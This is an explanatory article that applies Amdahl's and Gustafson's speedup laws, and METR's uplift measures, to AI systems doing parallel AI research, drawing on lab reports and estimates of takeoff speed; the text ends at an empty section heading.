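# Amdahl's and Gustafson's laws applied to parallel AI research labor and takeoff speed

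## Background: many AI researchers at once, and what "faster" can mean

Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law come from computer engineering and describe what a user gains when more processors work on a job. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued in 1967 that steps that can't be divided among processors soon limit how much faster a given job can finish. John Gustafson, at Sandia National Laboratories, answered in 1988 that people who get a bigger machine usually take on a bigger job, and that the gain measured on the bigger job keeps rising as processors are added. Both arguments apply whether the workers are processors, people, or copies of an AI system doing research. AI companies have begun to hand parts of their own research to AI systems, so the disagreement bears on how fast AI will improve.

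Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 AI researchers, all copies of one model, and a new data centre lets it run 100,000. If each copy takes three months to finish a project, the laboratory goes from 4,000 projects a year to 400,000, provided it has enough projects worth doing and enough computing power to test them. But suppose it wants one particular discovery, which requires eight projects that each start from the result of the one before. Those projects take two years with either number of copies. Few real discoveries require so strict a sequence. Extra copies could divide the work within a project or try several approaches at once, and the larger laboratory would then make the discovery sooner. Still, a laboratory can finish a hundred times as many projects and reach a particular discovery only a little earlier.

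### Latency and throughput

Engineers distinguish *latency*, the time from the start of a piece of work to its completion, from *throughput*, the amount of work completed per unit of time. Suppose a loaf of bread takes five hours to make: half an hour of mixing and shaping, four hours of rising, and half an hour in the oven. One baker makes 40 loaves a day. If the bakery adds nine more bakers and nine more ovens, its throughput rises to 400 loaves a day, but its latency is still five hours. Having two bakers work on the same dough may save ten minutes, but the dough still needs four hours to rise.

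People who write about AI research use "faster" to mean both higher throughput and a shorter wait for a particular result. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, contains an example of each. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that together cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its previous level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. This is a gain in throughput, since most of the fixes presumably did not have to wait for one another. In the other example, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude tried one setting after another until it found the one responsible. This shortened the wait for one particular answer to about two hours, from what Anthropic calls two to three days of normal work. Both human times are the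 company's own estimates, and nobody timed a person doing the same work.

### More copies, faster copies, better copies

A laboratory can use AI to add research labor in three ways. It can run more copies of a system, make each copy run faster, or build a better system that does things no number of copies of the old one could do. Making each copy run faster raises its *serial speed*, the rate at which a single worker or copy completes steps that must follow one another. The owner of the bakery can likewise hire more bakers, keep the dough in a warmer room where it rises sooner, or switch to soda bread, which does not need to rise.

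The number of copies gets most of the attention because it can become very large. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a laboratory that has finished training can use the same machines to run many copies. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought put the number at probably hundreds of thousands, each producing about ten words a second, and expected many millions within a few years. The larger figure assumes that when the laboratory finds a way to run the model with less computing power, it uses the saving to run more copies rather than to speed up each one.

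Forethought also considers the possibility that the first AI systems able to do all the work of AI research would have to think for thousands of seconds to produce what a human expert produces in one. Ten million such copies would supply the labor of only a few thousand experts. Each copy would also take thousands of times as long as an expert on any step that could not be divided among copies, so a single expert would finish a long chain of such steps before the ten million copies did.

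So equal amounts of labor are not equally useful. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates very roughly that AI now multiplies the labor of Anthropic's researchers by ten. She warns against picturing each of them as a team of ten, because such a team gets less than ten times as much done per hour as one person. She instead pictures a researcher who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. She relies on common experience, not a measurement, but there is a simple reason for the difference. One researcher who works ten times as fast can match ten ordinary ones with the same knowledge by doing their tasks in turn, but the ten can match the fast one only if the work splits into ten parts that can be done at the same time.

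Quality is harder to put on the same scale. Forethought distinguishes efficiency improvements, which let a system do about the same things with less computing power, from capability improvements, which let it do new things or do old ones better. It thinks capability improvements have mattered more, but its calculations count one as a "doubling" if it raises the total output of AI labor as much as doubling efficiency would. This is convenient but hides a difference in how the research gets done. A system with a better sense of which experiment to run next may need fewer experiments to reach a result, while twice as many copies without that improvement will run more experiments, which may or may not be as productive.

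Amdahl's and Gustafson's laws deal with the number of workers, so the subject here is *parallel labor*, meaning research that many people or AI copies do at the same time. The copies' speed and quality matter where they change what extra copies can achieve. Laboratories already use parallel labor on a small scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in mid-August, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) did 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labor in the company's research organisation. By mid-October, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least sixteen.

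### How AI research proceeds

How much those agents can help one another depends on the order of the work. A researcher has an idea for improving a model, perhaps a change in how it learns from its data. She writes the code, runs an experiment on a small model and reads the result, which suggests the next idea. Each step depends on the one before, so she can't interpret an experiment until it finishes. But a colleague can test a different idea at the same time, and she can run the same experiment with twenty different settings at once. A laboratory's work therefore consists of many short sequences of steps that run in parallel.

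Now and then the chains meet, when the laboratory combines the changes that worked in a large training run. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes a simplified sequence in which developers build a large computer, use it to train a model on a very large body of data, and then apply further techniques, such as fine-tuning, to bring out what the model has learned. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the time needed to train a new leading model at about three months, and notes that fine-tuning and similar later steps take much less. A change to the main training recipe that is found to work in the second month of such a run has to wait for the next run, no matter how many other changes are found to work that month.

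Work can also pile up at other stages. OpenAI lists several jobs that must all go right, since a failure in any of them can hold up the rest: designing improvements, writing tests of model performance, building the infrastructure to try the improvements at scale, catching bugs and unsafe behavior, and merging the winning ideas into the core training run. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take a growing share of its researchers' effort, and names computing power as another limit. At Anthropic, Claude writes so much code that human review has become the bottleneck, which the company considers a textbook example of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

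Anthropic argues that AI rarely advances by sudden insight. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If progress is mostly the sum of many small gains, a laboratory that produces more of them per year improves its models faster, and throughput matters more than when any particular result arrives. But small steps can depend on one another as much as large ones do, so the importance of small gains doesn't by itself show that throughput is the right measure. Researchers can't see what breaks before scaling up, or fix it before seeing it. Anthropic says progress mostly depends on how fast experiments run, how many can run at once and how quickly the results come back, and only the second is a matter of doing more in parallel.

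### Takeoff speed and the feedback loop

The order of the work matters more in AI research because a laboratory that uses AI systems to improve AI systems can use the improved systems for further research. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed humans in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned that such a machine could design machines better than itself, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. *Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI capability rises from about human level in research to far beyond it. Current estimates of how long this would take range from months to decades.

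In the software loop, AI systems do research that yields better software (training methods, data, and ways of using a finished model). Better software yields more capable AI systems, or more copies of the same ones, on the same chips, and these do the next round of research. Forethought distinguishes this loop from two slower ones, in which AI designs better chips or AI and robots build more of them. It takes many months to bring a new chip design into production and years to build a new factory, whereas the main delay in the software loop is about three months of training. Forethought therefore expects the software loop to start first. AI systems may find quicker ways to train, but a full turn of the loop will still take at least as long as training does, however many copies are at work.

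Whether the loop speeds up or dies down depends on two opposing effects. Each improvement enlarges the research workforce, but it also makes the next one harder to find, since researchers take the easy ones first. A laboratory that doubles its efficiency can run twice as many copies, but they may not find the next improvement in half the time. In Forethought's introductory toy model they do, because the model assumes pure throughput, with every copy writing one paper a month and progress depending only on the number of papers. Forethought's estimate of the real effect is more cautious. It expects fully automated research to begin soon with the labor of millions of excellent researchers, far more than the humans now at work, and supposes as a ballpark figure that the time AI software takes to double its efficiency would fall from about six months to one or two. A workforce larger by orders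 of magnitude would then make progress three to six times as fast.

OpenAI's November 2026 follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, describes humans as still central to AI research. It estimates that agents complete on their own 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. By Anthropic's own count, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises a report by outside investigators, who found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They attribute most of the acceleration to AI, largely in the role of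 research assistant. Outsiders cannot check that attribution because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the investigators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Agents do much worse when they have to find a new method by themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), David Owen and Lynette Bye of the research institute Epoch AI asked recent leading models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. The test covers only one technique so far.

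## Amdahl's fixed workload and Gustafson's scaled workload

A speedup is the time one worker would need for a job, divided by the time N workers need for the same job. Amdahl's law gives the *fixed-size speedup*, for a job that stays the same size however many workers join. Gustafson's law gives the *scaled speedup*, for the larger job that N workers can finish in a set time. Both laws split a job into serial steps, which must follow one another, and parallel steps, which any number of workers can share evenly, and both leave out the time workers spend coordinating.

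### Amdahl's ceiling

Suppose a researcher has to classify 5,940 survey answers. She spends an hour writing instructions and then a minute on each answer, so the job takes her 100 hours. If 1,023 colleagues join her, they have to wait for the instructions, but the group then classifies the answers in about six minutes. The job now takes about an hour and six minutes, which is a speedup of 91. A group ten times as large would reach 99. No group could get past 100, because writing the instructions still takes an hour.

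For the general case, let one worker's total time be 1 and let the serial fraction s be the share of it that goes to serial steps. N workers who share the remaining work get through it in (1 − s)/N, so the whole job takes them s + (1 − s)/N:

Fixed-size speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, (1 − s)/N shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/s. A serial fraction of 10% limits the speedup to 10, and one of 1% limits it to 100. Early workers also add more than later ones. With s at 1%, the first 99 workers reach a speedup of 50, and all later workers together can add at most another 50.

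On a large machine, even a tiny serial fraction greatly reduces the speedup. A computer with 1,024 processors and no serial steps would have a speedup of 1,024. If 0.1% of the one-processor run is serial, the speedup falls to 506. At 1% it falls to 91, and at 4% to 24.

Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, made his argument without equations. He started from the "housekeeping" that computers did to manage their data, which made up 40% of the instructions they executed in production runs. He thought that a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve that share, but that cutting it to a third of its size was highly improbable. Since housekeeping seemed to be sequential, he put the limit at five to seven times the speed of sequential processing. According to Sun and Ni (1992), in *Scalable Problems and Memory-Bounded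 Speedup*, Willis Ware later summarised Amdahl's argument as a formula. The formula gives nearly the same answer, with a ceiling of 5 if housekeeping takes 20% of the time and 7.5 if it takes 13%.

Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing gets faster by nearly the same factor. Making workers faster shortens the serial steps too, whereas adding workers doesn't. Amdahl also compared spending on one larger computer with spending on a second processor. Under Grosch's law, an engineering rule of thumb, a computer with twice the hardware would perform four times as well. Two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware and perform only about 1.8 times as well. These figures apply to 1960s machines, but the argument for serial speed doesn't depend on them.

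### Gustafson's larger job

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed problem run on different numbers of processors, which hardly anyone does outside academic research. Users who get a more powerful machine choose a finer grid or more time steps, and adjust them until the program takes about as long as they are willing to wait. Gustafson therefore thought it more realistic to hold the running time constant and let the job grow. Sun and Lu (2023), in *The Memory-Bounded Speedup Model and Its Impacts in Computing*, give the example of a weather service that gets a better computer. It may prefer to run a more detailed simulation and publish a more accurate forecast at the usual time, rather than publish the forecast earlier.

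So the derivation starts from the run on the large machine. Let N processors finish the larger job in time 1, and let s′ be the share of *that* time which goes to serial steps. Now imagine a single processor attempting the same job. It needs the same s′ for the serial steps, but it has to do by itself everything that N processors did side by side, and this takes it N(1 − s′). Its total time is s′ + N(1 − s′). The parallel run took 1, so this total is also the speedup:

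Scaled speedup = s′ + N(1 − s′) = N − (N − 1)s′

Gustafson credited the formula to his Sandia colleague E. Barsis, and some writers call it the Gustafson–Barsis law. The speedup has no upper limit, since every extra processor adds 1 − s′ to it. With s′ at 1%, the speedup is about 1,014 on 1,024 processors and about 10,138 on ten times as many. Engineers often call the fixed-workload case "strong scaling" and the growing-workload case "weak scaling".

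The survey researcher could do the same. If she is willing to wait 100 hours, the time the original job would have taken her alone, her 1,024 people can spend 99 hours classifying after the hour of writing and get through about six million answers. One person working without sleep would need more than eleven years to classify that many.

### The Sandia experiment

Sandia's NCUBE/ten computer had 1,024 processors, each with its own memory and direct links to ten others. Gustafson reported scaled speedups of 1,021 for a program that calculated the stress in a beam, 1,020 for one that simulated surface waves, and 1,016 for one that simulated an unstable fluid flow. He gave the serial fractions as 0.4 to 0.8 percent and asked how such speedups were possible, given Amdahl's argument. Amdahl's formula would give only about 110 to 200 for those fractions. Gustafson labelled them s, but they make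 sense only as s′, the serial share of the parallel run, because his own formula gives 1,020 for 0.4 percent and 1,016 for 0.8 percent. The label therefore makes his results seem to conflict with Amdahl's argument more than they did.

*Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube* (Gustafson, Montry and Benner, 1988), the full account, gives both kinds of speedup for the same programs on the same machine. With the job held fixed, the 1,024 processors were 502 to 637 times as fast as one. With a job that grew with the machine, they were 1,009 to 1,020 times as fast, slightly below the range in the shorter note. Even the fixed-size speedups were well above the 200 that Alan Karp had challenged the field to show on a real scientific application, and the team won his prize.

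The wave program shows how the fixed and scaled results differ. One processor took 12,780 seconds to simulate a grid of 192 by 192 points. When 1,024 processors split that grid, each had a patch of only 6 by 6 points, and the run took 20 seconds instead of the ideal 12.5. More than half of the lost time came from each processor working less efficiently on so small a patch, and about a third came from exchanging data. In the scaled run, each processor had a full patch of 192 by 192 points, so the machine simulated a grid of 6,144 by 6,144. This job was 1,024 times larger than the single-processor run but took 12,824 seconds, less than half a percent longer.

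Nobody ran the larger job on one processor, because it needed 340 megabytes of memory and each processor had half a megabyte. Gustafson and colleagues calculated that a single processor with enough memory would have taken 13.1 million seconds, or about five months, and that the fluid simulation would have taken one processor 3.6 years. Scaled speedups usually rely on a calculated single-processor time like this. The calculation was reliable here because the team had measured how fast each processor worked on a patch of the size it handled in the parallel run.

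The team also worked hard to shrink the serial part. Loading a program onto 512 processors one after another took 61 seconds. When processors that already had the program passed it on to others, loading took 1.3 seconds. The serial share of a job therefore depends partly on how people organise it.

### Why the two laws agree

The survey example gives a speedup of 91 in one case and 1,014 in the other, and both formulas give both numbers:

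| | Original job | Larger job |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to classify | 5,940 | about 6.1 million |
| Time for one worker | 100 hours | 101,377 hours |
| Time for 1,024 workers | 1.1 hours | 100 hours |
| Speedup | 91 | 1,014 |
| Serial share of the one-worker run (s) | 1% | 0.001% |
| Serial share of the 1,024-worker run (s′) | 91% | 1% |

Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 91 for s = 1% and 1,014 for s = 0.001%. Gustafson's gives 91 for s′ = 91% and 1,014 for s′ = 1%. The laws seem to conflict only if someone puts the same 1% into both formulas and overlooks that s and s′ are shares of different runs.

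A little algebra shows that this always works. Let a be the time the serial steps take and b the time one worker would need for everything else. One worker needs a + b and N workers need a + b/N, so the speedup is (a + b)/(a + b/N). Amdahl's s is a/(a + b), and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by a + b produces his formula. Gustafson's s′ is a/(a + b/N). The top of the fraction equals N(a + b/N) − (N − 1)a, and dividing by a + b/N produces his. To turn one serial fraction into the other:

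s = s′ / (s′ + N(1 − s′))

For N = 1,024 and s′ = 0.01, the serial fraction on one processor is 0.01 divided by 1,013.77, or about 0.00001. Gustafson and colleagues made the same conversion for their wave program, whose serial fraction was 0.0034 on the parallel run and about 0.000003 on the imagined one-processor run.

Karbowski (2018), in *Amdahl's and Gustafson-Barsis laws revisited*, proved that Gustafson's law follows from Amdahl's, using the fact that the serial steps of a job of a given size take the same time on any number of processors. He concluded that the popular claim that Gustafson overthrew Amdahl's law is wrong. Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, similarly writes that Gustafson's law takes Amdahl's form if the parallel share of the work rises with the number of processors. In the survey example, that share rises from 99% to 99.999%.

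Holtman and Gunther (2008), in *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability*, object that Gustafson's formula gives s′ for N = 0, so a computer without processors would still have some capacity. This objection has little force, because the derivation starts from a completed run, which requires at least one processor, and the formula correctly gives 1 for N = 1. Their more important objection is that engineers have found it extremely difficult to achieve speedups that keep rising in proportion to the number of processors. They prefer a formula with an extra term for coordination, under which adding processors can eventually slow the work down. The Sandia programs came close to proportional speedup, but they suited the machine unusually well because processors exchanged data mostly with their immediate neighbours.

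### What Gustafson assumed about the larger job

The formulas agree, so the dispute is about which jobs people want done and what happens to the serial steps as those jobs grow. Gustafson relied on the factual assumptions that the larger job is worth doing and that its serial part takes no longer than the original's.

Gustafson's formula counts all the work in the larger job, on the assumption that the user wants all of it. Six million survey answers count as 1,024 times as much work as 5,940. But if the researcher only wants to estimate the share of people who hold some opinion, 1,024 times as many answers from a random sample will narrow her margin of error by a factor of 32. She may well prefer to have the smaller survey in an hour.

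The Sandia wave simulation has the same weakness. Its larger grid was 32 times finer in each direction, and a finer grid requires proportionally shorter time steps. Gustafson and colleagues kept the number of steps the same, so the larger simulation covered only 1/32 as much simulated time. An engineer who wanted to simulate the same period would have had to wait 32 times as long or accept a grid only about ten times finer in each direction. Holding the number of steps constant was a sensible way to measure the machine, but it is less useful for measuring how much a user gained.

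Gustafson found that, to a first approximation, the time for loading programs, input and output, and other serial bottlenecks did not grow with the problem. In the wave program, the time lost to all overheads rose about sixfold, from about 7.5 seconds in the fixed-size run to 44 in the scaled one, but this hardly mattered because the job had grown 1,024 times.

Enlarging the job to fill a fixed time escapes Amdahl's ceiling only if the serial part stays small. If the serial part grew in step with the job, the serial share of the one-worker run would be the same for a job of any size, and so would the speedup, with the same ceiling of 1/s. Suppose the larger survey comes in batches of 5,940 answers, each batch in a new language, and one person has to write new instructions for each batch, which takes an hour. In 100 hours the 1,024 people could finish fewer than 100 batches, compared with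 the 1,024 they finished before.

Early evidence was mixed on whether housekeeping grows with the size of the job. Amdahl reported that the housekeeping share of production runs had been nearly constant for about ten years. Users presumably moved to larger jobs over that decade as computers improved, and if so, the housekeeping grew along with the jobs. At Sandia, it did not. The difference probably lies in the kind of work, since a physical simulation can grow by adding grid points that all need the same treatment.

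Karbowski considers a case in between, a job whose serial time grows in proportion to the problem's size n while its parallel work grows with n². The serial share still shrinks towards zero as n rises, and the speedup approaches the number of processors. But if the user sets a time limit, the serial steps will eventually fill it as n grows. For example, if a job starts with one hour of serial work and 99 hours of parallel work, and the limit is 100 hours, n can grow at most a hundredfold, however many processors there are, and the speedup can't exceed about 9,900. This ceiling is far above Amdahl's 100, but it would still limit a large enough number of workers.

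### When memory limits the job: the Sun–Ni law

A job can also stop growing because the machine runs out of memory. Xian-He Sun and Lionel Ni worked out this case in 1990. They assumed that each processor brings its own memory, so that N processors have N times as much, and that the user enlarges the job until it fills the memory, even if the run then takes longer. Let G(N) be the factor by which the parallel work grows, and let s again be the serial fraction of the original job on one processor:

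Memory-bounded speedup = (s + (1 − s)G(N)) / (s + (1 − s)G(N)/N)

The numerator is the time one processor would need for the enlarged job if it had enough memory, and the denominator is the time N processors need. If the job can't grow, G(N) is 1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's. If the parallel work grows in proportion to the number of processors, G(N) is N and the formula becomes Gustafson's.

In many calculations, the work grows faster than the memory needed. To multiply two square matrices with n rows each, a computer does about 2n³ operations and stores about 3n² numbers. Four times the memory allows twice as many rows, which take eight times the work, so G(N) is N to the power 3/2. For 16 processors and a serial fraction of 10%, Sun and Lu calculate a speedup of 15.6, compared with 6.4 from Amdahl's formula and 14.5 from Gustafson's. However, the enlarged job takes 3.7 times as long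 as the original did on one processor. A user who won't wait that long has to choose a smaller job, whose size is limited by time rather than memory.

Memory can also limit speedup. Sun and Ni describe a way of multiplying matrices without sending data between processors, in which each processor keeps a complete copy of one of the two matrices. The copies take up so much memory that, if the matrices have to stay square, the work can grow by a factor G(N) of at most 5.2, however many processors the machine has. With a serial fraction of 10%, this limits the speedup to about 48, compared with 10 under Amdahl's law and no limit under Gustafson's. The same formula applies to other resources that a larger job uses up, such as the computing power a laboratory needs for its experiments. If the laboratory adds workers but can't get more of that resource, G(N) stays close to 1 and the speedup is close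 to what Amdahl's law predicts.

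## Speedup on the old tasks, on the new tasks, and in value

Gustafson assumed that people who get a bigger machine want all of the bigger job it can do. Researchers who get AI agents also take on a bigger job, but they may not value the additional work as highly as their earlier work. In May 2026, METR published a way to measure *uplift*, the factor by which AI raises a worker's output, that accounts for this difference in value. METR distinguishes *old tasks*, which a worker would do on a typical day without AI, from *new tasks*, which she does on a typical day once AI is available, whether or not she uses AI for each one.

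Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it. Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the new tasks. Uplift in value is the value of what she produces in a day with AI, divided by the value of what she produced in a day without it. Under some simplifying assumptions, the measures always come in the same order:

Uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

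### How the measures match the two laws

METR doesn't mention Amdahl or Gustafson, but in simple cases Amdahl's law gives the speedup on the old tasks and Gustafson's law gives the speedup on the new tasks, which are the two outer measures. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher spends half of an eight-hour day coding and the other half reading, planning and talking to colleagues. AI then makes coding ten times faster and doesn't help with anything else.

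The old day's work now takes her 4.4 hours, of which 0.4 go to coding. The uplift on old tasks is 8 divided by 4.4, or 1.8. Amdahl's formula gives the same answer for N = 10 and s = 0.5, with the work that AI doesn't speed up in place of the serial steps and the tenfold speedup in place of ten workers.

She probably won't stop working after 4.4 hours. Suppose she still codes for four hours and spends four on everything else. Her coding would have taken 40 hours without AI, so the whole day's work would have taken 44. The uplift on the new tasks is 44 divided by 8, or 5.5, which is Gustafson's formula with s′ = 0.5. As with the survey answers, the same fraction gives two speedups because Amdahl's formula applies it to the day without AI and Gustafson's applies it to the day with AI.

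Calculating the uplift in value requires an assumption about how code and other work combine to produce research. Economists often use the Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a power that reflects its importance and multiplies the results. With equal weights, the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of code and other work. Ten times as much code with the same amount of other work is then worth √10, or about 3.2, times as much. Under this function, she also gets the most value by dividing her day equally, however fast coding gets, so the new day still has four hours of each.

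| Speedup in coding | Uplift on old tasks (Amdahl) | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks (Gustafson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |

METR works through the twofold and fivefold cases, and the same formulas give the rest. If AI only doubles the speed of coding, the choice of measure hardly matters. If it multiplies the speed by 100, the uplift on old tasks is still below its ceiling of 2, while the uplift on new tasks is 25 times as high. Neither the uplift on new tasks nor the uplift in value has a ceiling, but the uplift in value grows only with the square root of the speedup. In every row, the uplifts on old tasks, in value and on new tasks are the harmonic, geometric and arithmetic means of 1 and the speedup, which always increase in that order.

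### Why the uplift in value lies in between

The order doesn't depend on the Cobb-Douglas function. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove it in *Formal Uplift*, the mathematical companion to METR's note, for any case in which doubling all the work doubles its value, provided the worker divides her time to maximize value.

The proof compares what the researcher did with what she could have done. With AI, she could do 1.8 times as much of everything she used to do, which would be worth 1.8 times as much. She may find a better use for the time, so her uplift in value is at least 1.8. Without AI, she could have spent her eight hours on a scaled-down version of the new day, with 1/5.5 as much of everything, which would have been worth 1/5.5 as much. She chose the old day instead, presumably because it was worth at least that, so the new day is worth at most 5.5 times the old one.

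Economists have long used this reasoning to measure the cost of living, and METR traces the inequalities to work by Konüs in 1924. If food gets cheaper and rent doesn't, last year's shopping basket understates how much better off a shopper is, because she can now buy more food. This year's basket, priced at last year's prices, overstates the gain, because she wouldn't have bought that much food when it was expensive.

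The uplift in value lies between the two limits, and it is higher the better extra code can replace other work. If every result takes code and other work in fixed proportions, extra code on its own is worthless. The researcher would keep the old mix and do 1.8 times as much of both, so all three uplifts would be 1.8 and Amdahl's law would give the true gain. If code could replace everything else, she would code all day, and the uplift would be tenfold both on her new tasks and in value. Most research probably lies between these extremes.

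The assumptions can also fail. METR points out that people divide their time according to how much they think AI helps, which they may misjudge, and that they sometimes use AI to learn how to use it. There is no standard way to divide work into tasks, and it is hard to give people the right incentives. If such factors affect people's choices enough, uplift could be lower on new tasks than on old ones.

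### Cadillac tasks

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that someone does only because AI has made it much faster, and that adds much less value than the time saved would suggest. A coauthor of *Formal Uplift* began to build apps for his own use when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt. With earlier tools, they took too much effort to be worth building. An app that would have taken him months now took minutes, but Cunningham and Whitfill think it would be a mistake to conclude that his productivity had massively increased. He had built almost no apps before, which is evidence that they were worth little to him compared with the time they would have taken.

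Suppose an app would take 480 hours by hand and one hour with AI, and is worth as much to the researcher as two hours of her ordinary work. She spends one hour of her day on it and the other seven on work that AI doesn't speed up. Without AI, her day's work would have taken 487 hours, so her uplift on new tasks is about 61. The value of her day rises from eight hours of ordinary work to nine, an uplift of about 1.1. Cunningham and Whitfill show that with Cadillac tasks, the uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by any factor. They also suggest that such tasks help explain why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive with AI while economic growth remains modest.

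METR found such tasks in its own staff's work. In February 2026, it reported on 5,305 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used by seven members of its technical staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work that succeeded, and METR divided this by the time people had spent. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR treats them as soft upper bounds on uplift, partly because the model usually gave longer times than people did, and partly because the transcripts leave out everything people did without the agent. For one staff member, METR asked which of eight code changes would have happened without AI. The changes that wouldn't have happened made up about 47% of the estimated hours. Anthropic estimated from its own survey that people wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work.

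METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding, with a fourfold time saving, and four hours in meetings. It puts her total uplift at 2.5. This figure matches Gustafson's formula with s′ = 0.5, so it measures the uplift on new tasks. If code and other work have equal Cobb-Douglas weights, the value of her day only doubles.

In the transcripts, the staff member with the highest time saving averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. METR can't tell whether running more agents caused the higher savings, or whether the additional tasks were worth as much. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, developers had to complete their tasks one at a time, with or without AI, and METR now thinks this may have understated what AI can do for people who run several agents at once.

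Mixing old and new tasks in one calculation causes a similar problem. Tamkin and McCrory estimated in 2025 that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They took the 11% of work, weighted by wages, for which people regularly use Claude, and assumed that Claude makes it five times faster. METR objects that the 11% describes the old mix of work, while the fivefold speedup comes from requests that people chose to send to Claude. Claude may help a worker translate one paragraph five times faster without speeding up all the translating she used to do by as much. METR therefore thinks the estimate is probably too high, even though a calculation based on old tasks should give a lower bound.

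### From code to research at Anthropic

The most detailed attempt to estimate the uplift in value at an AI company starts from the amount of code its staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

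Thomas Kwa of METR asked in July 2026 how much additional research the additional code represents. He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that a line of code is still worth as much, and that AI speeds up only coding. With a Cobb-Douglas function, research output per person then rises by a factor of √8, or 2.83. Amdahl's formula would give an uplift of 1.8 on old tasks here, and Gustafson's would give 4.5 on new ones.

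Kwa then varied how easily code can replace other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers whose coding speeds up shift their time to other work, which becomes the bottleneck. Producing eight times as much code then requires coding to be about 23 times faster, and the uplift is 2.75. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend 83% of their time coding, coding needs to be only 4.8 times faster for the same code output, and the uplift is 2.91. The two uplifts are close partly by coincidence, because this assumption has almost no effect when code output rises by a factor near 7.4.

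If research needed code and other work in strictly fixed proportions, the amount of code could not rise eightfold. Even infinitely fast coding would only free the four hours a day that researchers once spent on it, so they could do at most twice as much other work and would need only twice as much code. Anthropic's figure is therefore evidence against applying the strictest form of Amdahl's law to a researcher's work, provided the additional code is useful.

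If AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, Kwa estimates that the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7, depending on how much of the earlier coding time went to unimportant code. His central estimate is a *serial* uplift of 2.5, meaning that every researcher works 2.5 times faster, rather than that there are 2.5 times as many researchers. If AI also makes the rest of their work 1.3 times faster, the basic estimate of 2.83 rises to 3.2. This is still far below the tenfold gain that Cotra very roughly estimated for Anthropic's researchers.

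Kwa says three problems could bring the true figure below 2. One is that AI may write more lines than a person would for the same task. In METR's trial, the ten developers who worked both with and without AI added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines on the tasks with AI. A middle value of 1.83 would reduce Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4 and the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise, because AI was writing most of the code both in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times its old level, and in mid-2026, when it was 8 times that level.

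Researchers may also write code they barely need. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. He suggests a lower limit on the value of such code. Most people at METR get a speedup of less than 25 on it, so code that would take an hour to write by hand must be worth at least 1/25 as much as an hour of ordinary coding, or they wouldn't write it even with AI.

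The third problem is that people may not choose their tasks rationally. Many find coding with AI fun and may do more of it than their research needs. They may also misjudge how much it helps. In METR's trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes some of this to inexperience with the tools, which Anthropic's staff don't share.

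Others at METR disagree with Kwa. His colleague Nate Rush agrees that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks one metric can't support such a firm conclusion. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times, and the case for an uplift above 2 fails. Kwa's simplest formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. Claude checked Kwa's mathematics, but no other person did.

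### From researchers to the pace of progress

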